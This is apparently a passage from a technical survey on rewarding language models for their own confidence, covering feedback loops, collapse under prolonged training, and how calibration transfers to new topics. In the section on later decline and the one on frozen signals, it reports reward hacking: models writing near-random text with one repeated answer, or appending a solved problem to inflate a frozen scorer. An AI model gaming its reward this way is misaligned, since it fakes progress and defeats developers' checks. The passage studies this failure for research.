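Most of the methods described so far use signals fixed before training. Tian and colleagues scored their drafts before DPO began. Tjandra and colleagues measured semantic entropy before fine-tuning, CoKE did the same with token probabilities, and Chaudhry and colleagues looked up each hedging phrase in advance. FISCORE's signal changes during training because its confidence reward depends on the model's latest answers.

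The Brier score penalizes exaggerated confidence, but a reward for confidence alone rises as the model becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. If the confidence signal also changes during training, such a reward can create a feedback loop.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35 and another wrong answer with probability 0.25. Each answer earns a reward equal to its own share. The update maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.5 and measures the distance from the current model. The solution is

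new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / 0.5)

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this rule in *No Free Lunch*. (They are not the Zhang groups behind R-Tuning and the training on P(True).) The three products are 0.40 × e^0.8 = 0.89, 0.35 × e^0.7 = 0.70 and 0.25 × e^0.5 = 0.41. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. Two sampled answers now agree 36.2% of the time, up from 34.5%, but the model is no more accurate. The table shows what happens when the update repeats, with each answer's reward set to its new share.

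| Updates | Most common wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 44% | 35% | 21% | 36% |
| 2 | 51% | 34% | 15% | 40% |
| 3 | 62% | 29% | 9% | 48% |
| 4 | 78% | 18% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 86% |
| 6 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 97% |

An answer gains probability when its current probability is above roughly the average reward, which is also the chance that two sampled answers agree. The right answer starts just above that average, but it falls below after one update and keeps losing probability from then on.

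If the 40% answer had been correct, the same training would have raised accuracy from 40% to 99%, because the reward is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for majority voting, where training drives the model's most probable answer towards a probability of 1 whether or not it is correct.

The loop therefore helps when the most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model gets 45% of its sampled answers right, and its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions. If the loop acted on each question separately, accuracy would rise to 60%. But the model would then give the same answer to a question every time, so its measured confidence would be 100% and its calibration error would be 0.40. A safeguard that withholds inconsistent answers would no longer withhold anything.

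### Early gains in mathematics

Most experiments with such rewards use mathematics, where a program can easily check the results afterwards. Researchers have tried several rewards:

- Low entropy: the negative of the average token entropy.
- Self-certainty: the average of KL(U ‖ p) over the tokens of the answer, where p is the model's distribution for the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
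- Majority agreement: 1 if the final answer matches the most common one among the samples, and 0 otherwise.

Entropy depends mostly on the likely tokens. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model assigns to the unlikely ones.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, sampling seven solutions to each. The table compares their self-certainty reward with two others. MATH500 is a test of 500 problems from MATH, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

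| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 39.8% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 37.9% |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as using an answer key. Rewarding self-certainty came close to the answer key in mathematics and did better than it in programming. A random reward made the same model much worse, so training alone doesn't explain the gains. Rewarding self-certainty made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, the test here that depends most on knowledge.

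*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy and reports consistent improvements for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models on mathematics and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Confidence near the end of an answer seemed to matter most.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math 7B for agreeing with the majority of its 32 answers to each problem. The model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data roughly doubled at its peak.

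Some of the early gains come from presentation. Before training with self-certainty, Qwen2.5 3B solved 291 of the MATH500 problems in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but it put 31 of those answers in the wrong format. After 20 updates it solved 289 and formatted all but one correctly. Its official score rose although it solved no more problems. After 40 updates it solved only 261. (The paper prints 235, because its table swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.)

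### Later decline

Zhang and colleagues followed several models for 80 updates. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Low entropy | 52.4% | 54.0% | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
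| Qwen3 1.7B | Low entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Low entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

The paper's abstract says performance falls below its starting level as training continues. This happens when self-certainty is rewarded in every model here except the one trained specially for mathematics. Rewarding low entropy does not cause this drop in the two Qwen3 models, at least on this test and within 80 updates.

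The Instruct model, already trained to follow instructions, got worse from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low initial entropy, which left less uncertainty to remove. When they blended its weights with the base model's in different proportions, the blends with higher initial entropy improved, while the others barely did.

Zhang and colleagues' results for self-certainty also conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. Both groups trained Qwen2.5 3B on the same problems, with 128 problems per update and a KL coefficient of 0.005. After about 60 updates, Zhao and colleagues report 61.2% on MATH500 and Zhang and colleagues report 49.6%. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed near its peak through a second pass over the data. The difference may come from a setting such as the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues had to lower the learning rate, simplify the prompt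 and sample more answers for larger models, which collapsed at the start of training under the original settings.

The decline is clearer in longer runs. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply. At the same point, agreement among the answers jumped and the model moved far from its starting point. It began writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. A model that gives the same answer to every question agrees with itself perfectly, a possibility the worked example doesn't cover because it treats each question separately.

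*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found failures under prolonged training in every combination of model and subject except Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on mathematics. Even there, only training on majority agreement remained stable, while training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 updates. That model's steady rise in the table above might therefore have ended with longer training.

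Zhao and colleagues also tried other rewards based on probability, which failed too. Rewarding low entropy made Qwen2.5 1.5B repeat a single character whatever the prompt. Rewarding the log-probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the total. Normalising by length led to overlong ones.

### What happens to the confidence signal

Falling accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has become overconfident. Zhang and colleagues infer overconfidence from the model's writing. They counted 14 words, including "but", "wait" and "maybe", that often accompany a change of direction in a chain of reasoning. In Qwen2.5 3B, these words fell from 0.7% to 0.3% of the text. On one algebra problem, the untrained Qwen3 1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 80 updates with the entropy reward, the model answered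 −5x + 3 without checking its arithmetic. This is plausible evidence of hastier reasoning, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether self-certainty still separated right answers from wrong ones after training. They used the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which gives the AUROC when divided by the number of right–wrong pairs. Self-certainty rose overall, and it separated right from wrong answers better in the model trained on it than in the untrained model or the one trained on correct answers. So a confidence signal that changes during training does not always become less informative, at least within the length of their runs. The test does not measure calibration, because self-certainty is not a probability and so cannot be compared directly with accuracy.

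Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that low entropy does not guarantee correct reasoning and that rewarding confidence helps only where confidence correlates with correctness. Low surprisal (−log p) does not guarantee correctness either. A surprisal of 0.03 means that the model had a 97% chance of writing that token, not that the sentence has a 97% chance of being true. Training that lowers surprisal directly raises the token's probability, but it makes the sentence more likely to be true only by chance or where confidence correlates with correctness.

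### Uncertainty as a weight on learning

Uncertainty can also control how much a model learns from a question, while rewards still depend on an answer key. SEED-GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises, makes smaller updates on questions with high semantic entropy, on the theory that answers that vary widely in meaning give a noisy training signal. This avoids the feedback loop because the model isn't rewarded for giving answers that agree, but the method has other problems.

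Another team, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, argues that the weight suppresses some of the most useful questions. The usual algorithm computes an answer's advantage as

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model's ten answers split evenly between two meanings, so semantic entropy is 0.69. If one meaning is right, five answers have an advantage of +1 and five have −1, and the model can learn a lot. If both are wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. Semantic entropy gives both questions the same weight. It gives full weight to a question when all ten answers agree, although the rewards are again equal and the model learns nothing. Gekhman's finding that a model gained most from facts it knew only some of the time also suggests that questions with a mix of right and wrong answers are the most useful for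 training.

The second objection is that semantic entropy doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. It counts a slip in the last line of a sound argument as much as a completely mistaken approach, though the two need very different corrections. The proposed replacement measures both the distance between answers and how much their rewards vary. The paper reports better results on reading-comprehension and mathematics tests. It uses "calibration gap" to mean the mismatch between entropy and reward, so these results don't show that the model's confidence became better calibrated.

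### Combining entropy with stated confidence

Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, use confidence rewards explicitly against hallucination. The model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence. One part of the reward penalises sudden spikes in token entropy during the reasoning, another pays for the required format, and a third is

R = (2a − 1)(2q − 1)

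where q is the stated confidence and a the outcome, as in the Brier score. The entropy part needs no answer key, but this part does.

Unlike the Brier score, this formula rewards a model for stating confidence that is more extreme than its chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.16 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. Below a 50% chance, stating 0% earns the most reward. Taken to its limit, training on this formula would therefore teach a model to state only 0% or 100%. A wrong answer stated with 0% confidence also earns the maximum of 1, the same as a right answer stated with 100% confidence.

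Training consisted of only one pass over 100 problems, but the reported calibration still improved. For Qwen3 0.6B, expected calibration error on another 100 problems fell from 0.42 to 0.19. It fell to 0.24 with only the stated-confidence signal and to 0.31 with only the entropy signal. The starting figure of 0.42 is doubtful, because the paper also reports an average absolute gap of 0.38 between the untrained model's confidence and the outcome, and calibration error can't exceed that gap on the same answers. The two figures may cover different answers, since only 52% of the untrained model's answers had the right format.

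Accuracy rose from 34% to 37%. The paper calls this significant, but on 100 problems a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The paper also counts faulty reasoning as "hallucination", and the experiment tested mathematics, with no factual questions.

### From mathematics to facts

The gains and collapses reported above for rewarding low entropy, self-certainty and agreement are changes in accuracy on reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, with some in programming and science. None of those figures measures how often a model invents dates, people or references.

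Rewarding confidence may work less well on facts than on mathematics. Sound approaches to a mathematics problem lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones, so the most common answer is often right. But a model can't work out a birthday it never learned. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the disagreement showed that it was guessing. A reward for agreement could make it settle on one of them. It would be wrong as often as before, but its answers would now be consistent, so sampling couldn't detect the error.

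This is a prediction from the feedback loop, not an experimental result. On factual tasks, FISCORE, which also used an answer key, raised accuracy, while Goodfire's early reward, based on Gemma's own ratings, increased hallucination. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to show that the answer key caused the different results.

### Slowing or breaking the loop

Freezing the signal is the most direct remedy, but experiments with it have given opposite results. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every training problem, then trained against the winning answers. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with votes updated during training. Zhao and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of the starting model to score the self-certainty of each new answer. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to raise its score by appending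 a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its accuracy collapsed, while the version with a signal that was updated during training remained stable.

The difference probably comes from what each group froze. Goodfire's frozen probes still score new text, so the model can find text that they score too highly. The model can't exploit the stored drafts that Tian and colleagues used for DPO in this way, because they stay the same whatever it writes.

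Stored answers also preserve the starting model's mistakes. In the worked example, keeping the rewards fixed at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for all six updates would still raise the wrong answer's probability to 63%, compared with 99% when the rewards change.

A KL penalty restrains the loop if it measures the distance from the starting model. In the worked example, a coefficient of 0.5 would leave the wrong answer at about 57% and the right one at 28%, while a coefficient of 0.005 would leave the wrong answer at almost 100%. Real training programs often rescale the rewards, so these coefficients are only a rough guide. Still, the decline in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues happened despite a coefficient of 0.005, and the collapse on DAPO happened despite one of 0.001.

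Zhao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient from zero to 0.01. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 59.8% and 61.8%, but on LiveCodeBench it ranged from 8.1% with no penalty to 15.3% with a coefficient of 0.005. The penalty therefore seems to matter more for tasks unlike the training data.

Early stopping requires a few problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point, so the small sample was enough. Stopping at peak accuracy may not prevent overconfidence, though. After the first update in the worked example, agreement has already grown but accuracy has not fallen, so a developer who watched only accuracy would see nothing wrong. Measuring calibration on the same held-out problems would reveal the change without requiring more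 labels.

Choosing easier questions also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO questions on which the starting model's answers agreed most, which requires no answer key. The model kept improving over three passes and became about as accurate as one trained with correct answers on the full set. This fits the condition for the loop to help, since an answer is more likely to be right when a large majority of the model's attempts agree on it. On factual questions, the same filter would still let through misconceptions that the model repeats every time.

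Mixing in verified answers gives the reward some independent evidence, but the way of mixing matters. The table shows results from Zhao and colleagues for Qwen2.5 3B. (Their figure for one pass with correct answers on GSM8K differs by a point from the one in their main comparison.)

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, one pass | 79.2% | 61.2% |
| Correct answers, one pass | 83.6% | 63.6% |
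| Equal mix of both, one pass | 81.7% | 63.2% |
| Correct answers, two passes | 83.4% | 64.4% |
| Self-certainty, then correct answers | 83.8% | 67.2% |

Averaging self-certainty with answer correctness did slightly worse than using correct answers alone. Training on self-certainty first and correct answers second did best, but it solved only 14 more of the 500 problems in MATH500 than two passes with correct answers. It also requires a correct answer for every problem in the second pass.

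## Whether the gains carry over to new subjects, tasks and models

An answer key covers only the training questions, but people will ask the finished model about many other things. Out-of-domain tests use subjects, datasets or tasks that were absent from the training data. The table lists these tests for four methods from earlier sections. Tjandra and colleagues trained models to refuse when semantic entropy was high, Tian and colleagues trained them to prefer their better drafts, Huang and colleagues trained them to say "I am unsure" (ConfQA), and Liu and colleagues trained them to state a faithful confidence score.

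| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by semantic entropy | Other question sets | Four question sets, sentence-length answers | AED (lower is better) | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| Refusal by semantic entropy | Other question sets | Four question sets, short answers | AED (lower is better) | 0.525 | 0.473 |
| Preferred drafts, scored against Wikipedia | Medical questions | Biographies | Facts correct | 77.4% | 79.6% |
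| Preferred drafts, scored against Wikipedia | Biographies | Medical questions | Facts correct | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| ConfQA | DBPedia | IMDB | Right / wrong answers | 44.8% / 21.0% | 32.5% / 4.2% |
| ConfQA | DBPedia | CRAG | Right / wrong answers | 58.7% / 25.7% | 39.4% / 4.4% |
| ConfQA | DBPedia | SimpleQA | Right / wrong answers | 20.0% / 35.9% | 4.9% / 2.1% |
| Faithful confidence, Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | Nine other tasks | Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.83 |
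| Faithful confidence, Qwen3 8B | PopQA | Nine other tasks | Faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Tian and colleagues ran their cross-task test only on the variant that scores drafts against Wikipedia, so the small gains in those two rows are not evidence about training on the model's own confidence.

### Refusals on unfamiliar questions

The averages for semantic entropy combine very different results from individual test sets. With sentence-length answers, AED fell from 0.583 to about 0.54 on SQuAD and from 0.448 to about 0.43 on Natural Questions, but hardly changed on BioASQ. On TriviaQA, where Llama 3 8B again had few errors to avoid, it rose from 0.192 to between 0.210 and 0.223, depending on the training set. The caution the model had learned from other data probably lost it more in right answers than it gained in avoided errors.

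The published averages also count SQuAD twice, once for models trained on a single question set and once for the model trained on the other three together. The method helps most on SQuAD, so counting each test set once shrinks the average improvement from 0.019 to about 0.011 for sentences and from 0.052 to about 0.043 for short answers.

ConfQA was trained on simple questions from DBPedia. The IMDB questions are of the same kind, but about films, while CRAG adds questions that require comparison or reasoning. On both, about 90% of the answers the trained model still gave were right, slightly more than the 86% on DBPedia. The results on SimpleQA were weaker. The model answered only 7% of the questions and got three in ten of those wrong, so its error rate fell to a low level mainly because it had almost stopped answering.

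The choice of training questions can matter as much as the method. Huang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B with R-Tuning, a label-based method. Training on MMLU questions raised the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA from 35.9% to 41.7% and hardly changed it on CRAG. Training on DBPedia questions lowered the rate to about 13% on both. Question format may contribute to this difference, along with the simplicity of the DBPedia facts. MMLU is multiple choice, while both test sets ask for free text.

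A stricter method in the same comparison used an answer as a training target only if the model was right in at least four of five attempts. The resulting model attempted fewer than 1% of SimpleQA questions.

### Faithful confidence on other tasks

The nine tasks in the last two rows of the table were not entirely new to the model, although these rows look like the strongest example of transfer. Liu and colleagues restricted only the reinforcement learning to PopQA, and the supervised fine-tuning before it had covered all ten tasks. The test therefore shows that reinforcement learning on one task improved a behaviour the model had already been trained to show on all ten.

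The gains from standard reinforcement learning did not carry over to other tasks for one model, Qwen3 8B. Training raised its faithfulness on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered its average on the other nine tasks from 0.54 to 0.48. The version that gives extra weight to accurate self-judgements reached 0.85 on PopQA and averaged 0.83 on the other tasks. The difference between the two methods was smaller with Llama, since standard training already averaged 0.77 on the other tasks.

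Replacing PopQA with a dataset on mathematics, hallucination detection or unanswerable questions gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81 over the ten tasks, so the choice of reinforcement learning dataset makes little difference to the result.

The paper compares its method with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), an earlier supervised method that takes its targets from agreement among samples, without an answer key. FUT's gains were small, but they were about as large on other tasks as on PopQA, its training set. After FUT, Llama scored 0.69 on PopQA and between 0.63 and 0.70 on the other tasks, and Qwen3 8B scored lower on PopQA than on eight of the nine others. Liu and colleagues write that FUT works mainly on tasks similar to PopQA, but their own results don't support this. Qwen3 8B's accuracy also fell sharply after FUT, from 55% to 38%.

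### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

None of these tests shows which signal the trained model is using on an unfamiliar question. It might detect that its answer is wrong, or it might only detect that its answers would vary. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They used ten open-weight models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions, which allow an exact calculation instead of sampling:

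1. The original model reads a question with its options and, without writing out any reasoning, assigns a probability to each option. The probability of the correct option is the model's accuracy on that question.
2. The researchers make a trainable copy by adding LoRA weights and a linear probe that reads the final layer.
3. The copy reads the same question with an instruction to estimate its chance of being right. Training minimises the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy.
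4. The copy then rates questions on topics that the training left out.

The target is thus a fixed signal, and it comes from an answer key. The copy gives its estimate before answering, as with P(IK).

Output consistency comes from the same probabilities. If H is their entropy and M the number of options, it is

consistency = 1 − H / log M

This is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when the options are equally likely. Suppose the question about the bridge has four options and 1955 is correct:

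| 1955 | 1953 | 1950 | 1957 | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A copy would rate the first and last rows very differently if it had learned to predict accuracy, but the same if it had learned to detect consistency.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA (a collection of medical exam questions) and a program that generates arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had four-option and ten-option versions. Each topic went entirely into either the training set or the test set. For example, the medical test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the arithmetic test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number. A search over 10,000 random splits picked the ones in which the training and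 test sets were about equally hard for the models.

Before training, the confidence that the models stated as a percentage had almost no relation to their accuracy on the test topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the confidence given by the probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The two figures are not fully comparable because they measure confidence differently, but an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so there was no better baseline.

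On the held-out medical topics, the trained Qwen3.5 9B's confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The trained model greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the original model reliably picked the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although accuracy on many questions was lower. For most models, confidence also correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on MedMCQA and both versions of MMLU-Pro, where the average difference was 0.12.

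Arithmetic gave the opposite result. For Qwen3.5 9B, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between training and test questions. One-digit multiplications closely resemble the one-digit additions and two-digit multiplications used in training, whereas anatomy questions are a poor guide to ophthalmology questions.

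Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the confidence of copies trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and general ones. The second used a separate model that turns text into vectors to measure the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to the 100 most similar training questions. The further away a question was, the closer the copy's confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance leaves much of the variation between questions unexplained.

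The training may still have worked. Suppose that, on a new topic, a model gives nearly all its probability to one option on 100 questions and is right on 80 of them. If nothing else distinguishes the 20 errors, a confidence of about 0.8 on every question minimises the squared difference between confidence and correctness. Basing confidence on consistency is then the best available policy, and it can produce good calibration on average, but it can't identify the 20 errors.

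### Consistency first, accuracy later

On the medical and general questions, the copies began to follow consistency early in training, and that correlation then stayed stable. They came to predict accuracy later, almost perfectly, but only on the training questions. On the held-out topics, consistency remained the better match however long training continued. For this test, the researchers extended the medical training from one pass through the data to eight. On arithmetic, the copies switched from consistency to accuracy almost at once, on both training and test questions.

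The late gain therefore looks like a memory of which questions the model gets right. Yax and colleagues compare the late gain to an outside observer learning someone's strengths from past results, and the early gain to reading one's own state. A developer who looked only at the training questions would see confidence improving long after the part that transfers had stopped.

The probe sits at the end of the network, where the model is about to compute the option probabilities. Consistency is a simple function of those probabilities, so the probe might just be picking up consistency from that nearby computation. To test this, the researchers retrained every copy with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On the medical and general questions, confidence still followed consistency more closely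 than it followed accuracy, by about the same margin as before. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely, but that difference mostly disappeared. The information about consistency is therefore present well before the output, while the record of past results seems to depend on later layers.

The experiment tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, answered without reasoning. The researchers also compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so the experiment did not test a single model that answers and rates at once. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, however, so a developer could switch the added weights on to rate a question and off to answer it.

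### Labels against uncertainty on new topics

On questions like those in training, correctness labels usually matched or beat uncertainty as a training signal. If models mostly carry consistency over to new topics, whatever the labels were, the advantage of correctness labels should shrink there. The refusal experiments by Tjandra and colleagues don't show this change. Semantic entropy, with Llama 3 70B grouping the answers, beat correctness labels on both familiar and new questions, by slightly more on the familiar ones. It had the lower AED in 23 of 26 out-of-domain comparisons. With sentence-length answers, training on correctness labels gave an average AED of 0.438, worse than the 0.425 without training.

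Training on labels did worst when the training questions were harder than the test questions. Label-based training on SQuAD worsened AED on BioASQ from 0.318 to 0.451, while training on entropy gave 0.327. Llama got most of the SQuAD questions wrong, so most of the training targets were refusals, and the model probably learned to refuse often as well as when to refuse. The entropy method had a tunable threshold, which may have protected it from this.

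The quality of the entropy estimate mattered as well. When the smaller DeBERTa grouped the answers by meaning, the out-of-domain average for sentences was 0.432, also worse than without training.

Other studies fit the prediction better. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, labels did better than token probability on familiar questions but mostly worse on unfamiliar ones. The semantic entropy probes that Kossen and colleagues trained did as well as correctness probes on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues reported that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset often failed on others, and transferred best between tasks that require similar skills. We would expect this if such probes partly learn which questions in their own dataset the model tends to get wrong.

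However, the signal that carries over best does not detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues trained probes that detected many of these errors, but each probe did so only on the dataset it was trained on. Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that the probes could lose much of this ability on a new subject.

### Turning consistency into a number

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) trained larger models that both answer and state their confidence. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 70B. The method uses only sampled answers and doesn't need access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it to GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

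For each training question, the model answers ten times. The most common answer becomes the target answer, and its share of the ten is the consistency score, s. The target confidence is

c = a(s) + noise

where a(s) is the accuracy of all answers in that dataset with the same score, and the noise is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. In MMLU-Pro, for instance, an answer that appears eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time, so its target confidence would be about 0.35. The answer key affects the number but never the answer, which is why accuracy stayed about the same in most tests. The noise only makes the stated values more varied. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values with it and 12 without.

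The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, and the new domains were medicine (MetaMedQA), law (LegalBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Some MetaMedQA questions are about fictional conditions, for which the right choice is "I don't know". Each table cell shows three figures: before training, after training to rate single answers, and after joint training on a second task described below.

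| Test questions | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini, calibration error | Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (in training) | 0.52, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.51, 0.71, 0.76 | 0.54, 0.06, 0.02 |
| GSM8K (in training) | 0.53, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.62, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.05, 0.08 |
| TriviaQA (in training) | 0.75, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.42, 0.08, 0.11 | 0.73, 0.76, 0.77 | 0.27, 0.08, 0.07 |
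| Medicine (new) | 0.71, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.23, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.54, 0.71, 0.75 | 0.27, 0.09, 0.05 |
| Law (new) | 0.58, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.64, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.08, 0.03 |
| Misconceptions (new) | 0.67, 0.73, 0.76 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.13 | 0.66, 0.67, 0.63 | 0.08, 0.18, 0.18 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, training to rate single answers raised AUROC by an average of 0.17 within the training domains and 0.05 in new ones. Calibration error fell by 0.57 within the training domains and 0.03 in new ones. Part of this difference arises because Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions that the model always answered the same way, which made the test sets for the training domains unusually hard. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 46% of the full GSM8K set but only 23% of the version used for testing. A model that claims 90% confidence is much more overconfident on such a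 set, so it has more room to improve.

Both models improved in medicine and law, though an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75 means that some wrong answers still get higher confidence than right ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, calibration got worse in both models. This version of TruthfulQA has two options per question, and the models got about 80% right. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and the models got about half right. The most likely reason for the worse calibration seems to be that the same consistency score can correspond to quite different accuracies on the two benchmarks, so a model that learned to convert scores to confidence on hard questions would understate its confidence on easier ones.

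Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw consistency scores, which don't require an answer key. The model separated right answers from wrong ones as well as when it was trained with the key, but its calibration error was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08 because the raw scores were overconfident. The comparison covered only the training domains. The result suggests that a developer entering a new field could rely on an existing model's ranking of its answers and use a modest set of graded questions from that field to correct its confidence scores.

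Training on a single dataset transferred poorly. Training GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA alone raised its AUROC on MMLU-Pro only from 0.53 to 0.55, and training it on GSM8K alone lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71. Training on TriviaQA alone also reduced the share of GSM8K problems the model solved from 21% to 6%, so the general finding that accuracy is unaffected has at least one serious exception.

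### Rating one answer and comparing two

In the second task of the Steyvers experiments, the model is given two questions and must choose the one it is more likely to answer correctly. It is trained to choose the question with the higher consistency score. If a model has a single internal estimate of confidence, it should be able to use it for both tasks, so training on either task should help with the other.

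Training on one task improved performance on that task but mostly didn't carry over to the other. In medicine, for example, training on comparisons raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate of picking the more consistent of two questions from 67% to 75%. But it didn't make the model better at rating single answers in the new domains, where AUROC fell by 0.02. Training on ratings made GPT-4.1-mini slightly worse at picking the more consistent question. Transfer results for Llama were similar.

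Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. Both tasks may instead draw on the same signal, with fine-tuning mainly teaching the model to express it in one format. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer who trains a model to state percentages can't assume that it will also refer the right questions to a human expert or decline the right ones, though the study did not test refusal.

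Training on both tasks together improved ratings in medicine and law for both models, and by more than training on ratings alone, as the table shows. The results for comparisons were mixed. Relative to training on comparisons alone, joint training raised the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini picked the more consistent question in the new domains from 67% to 73%, but lowered Llama's rate from 69% to 66%. Joint training presumably also gave the models more examples, so the gains may not be due entirely to the variety of tasks.

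### Longer answers and larger models

Most of the tests above use answers of a few words or a single sentence. Tjandra and colleagues trained separate models for short and sentence-length answers and tested neither on the other format. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing a change in length, since PopQA questions have short factual answers and their evaluation includes worked solutions to mathematics problems. Llama's faithfulness on the mathematics problems rose from 0.48 to 0.84. However, the earlier fine-tuning had included such problems, and whether solutions agree with each other is a different question from whether thirty claims in a biography are true.

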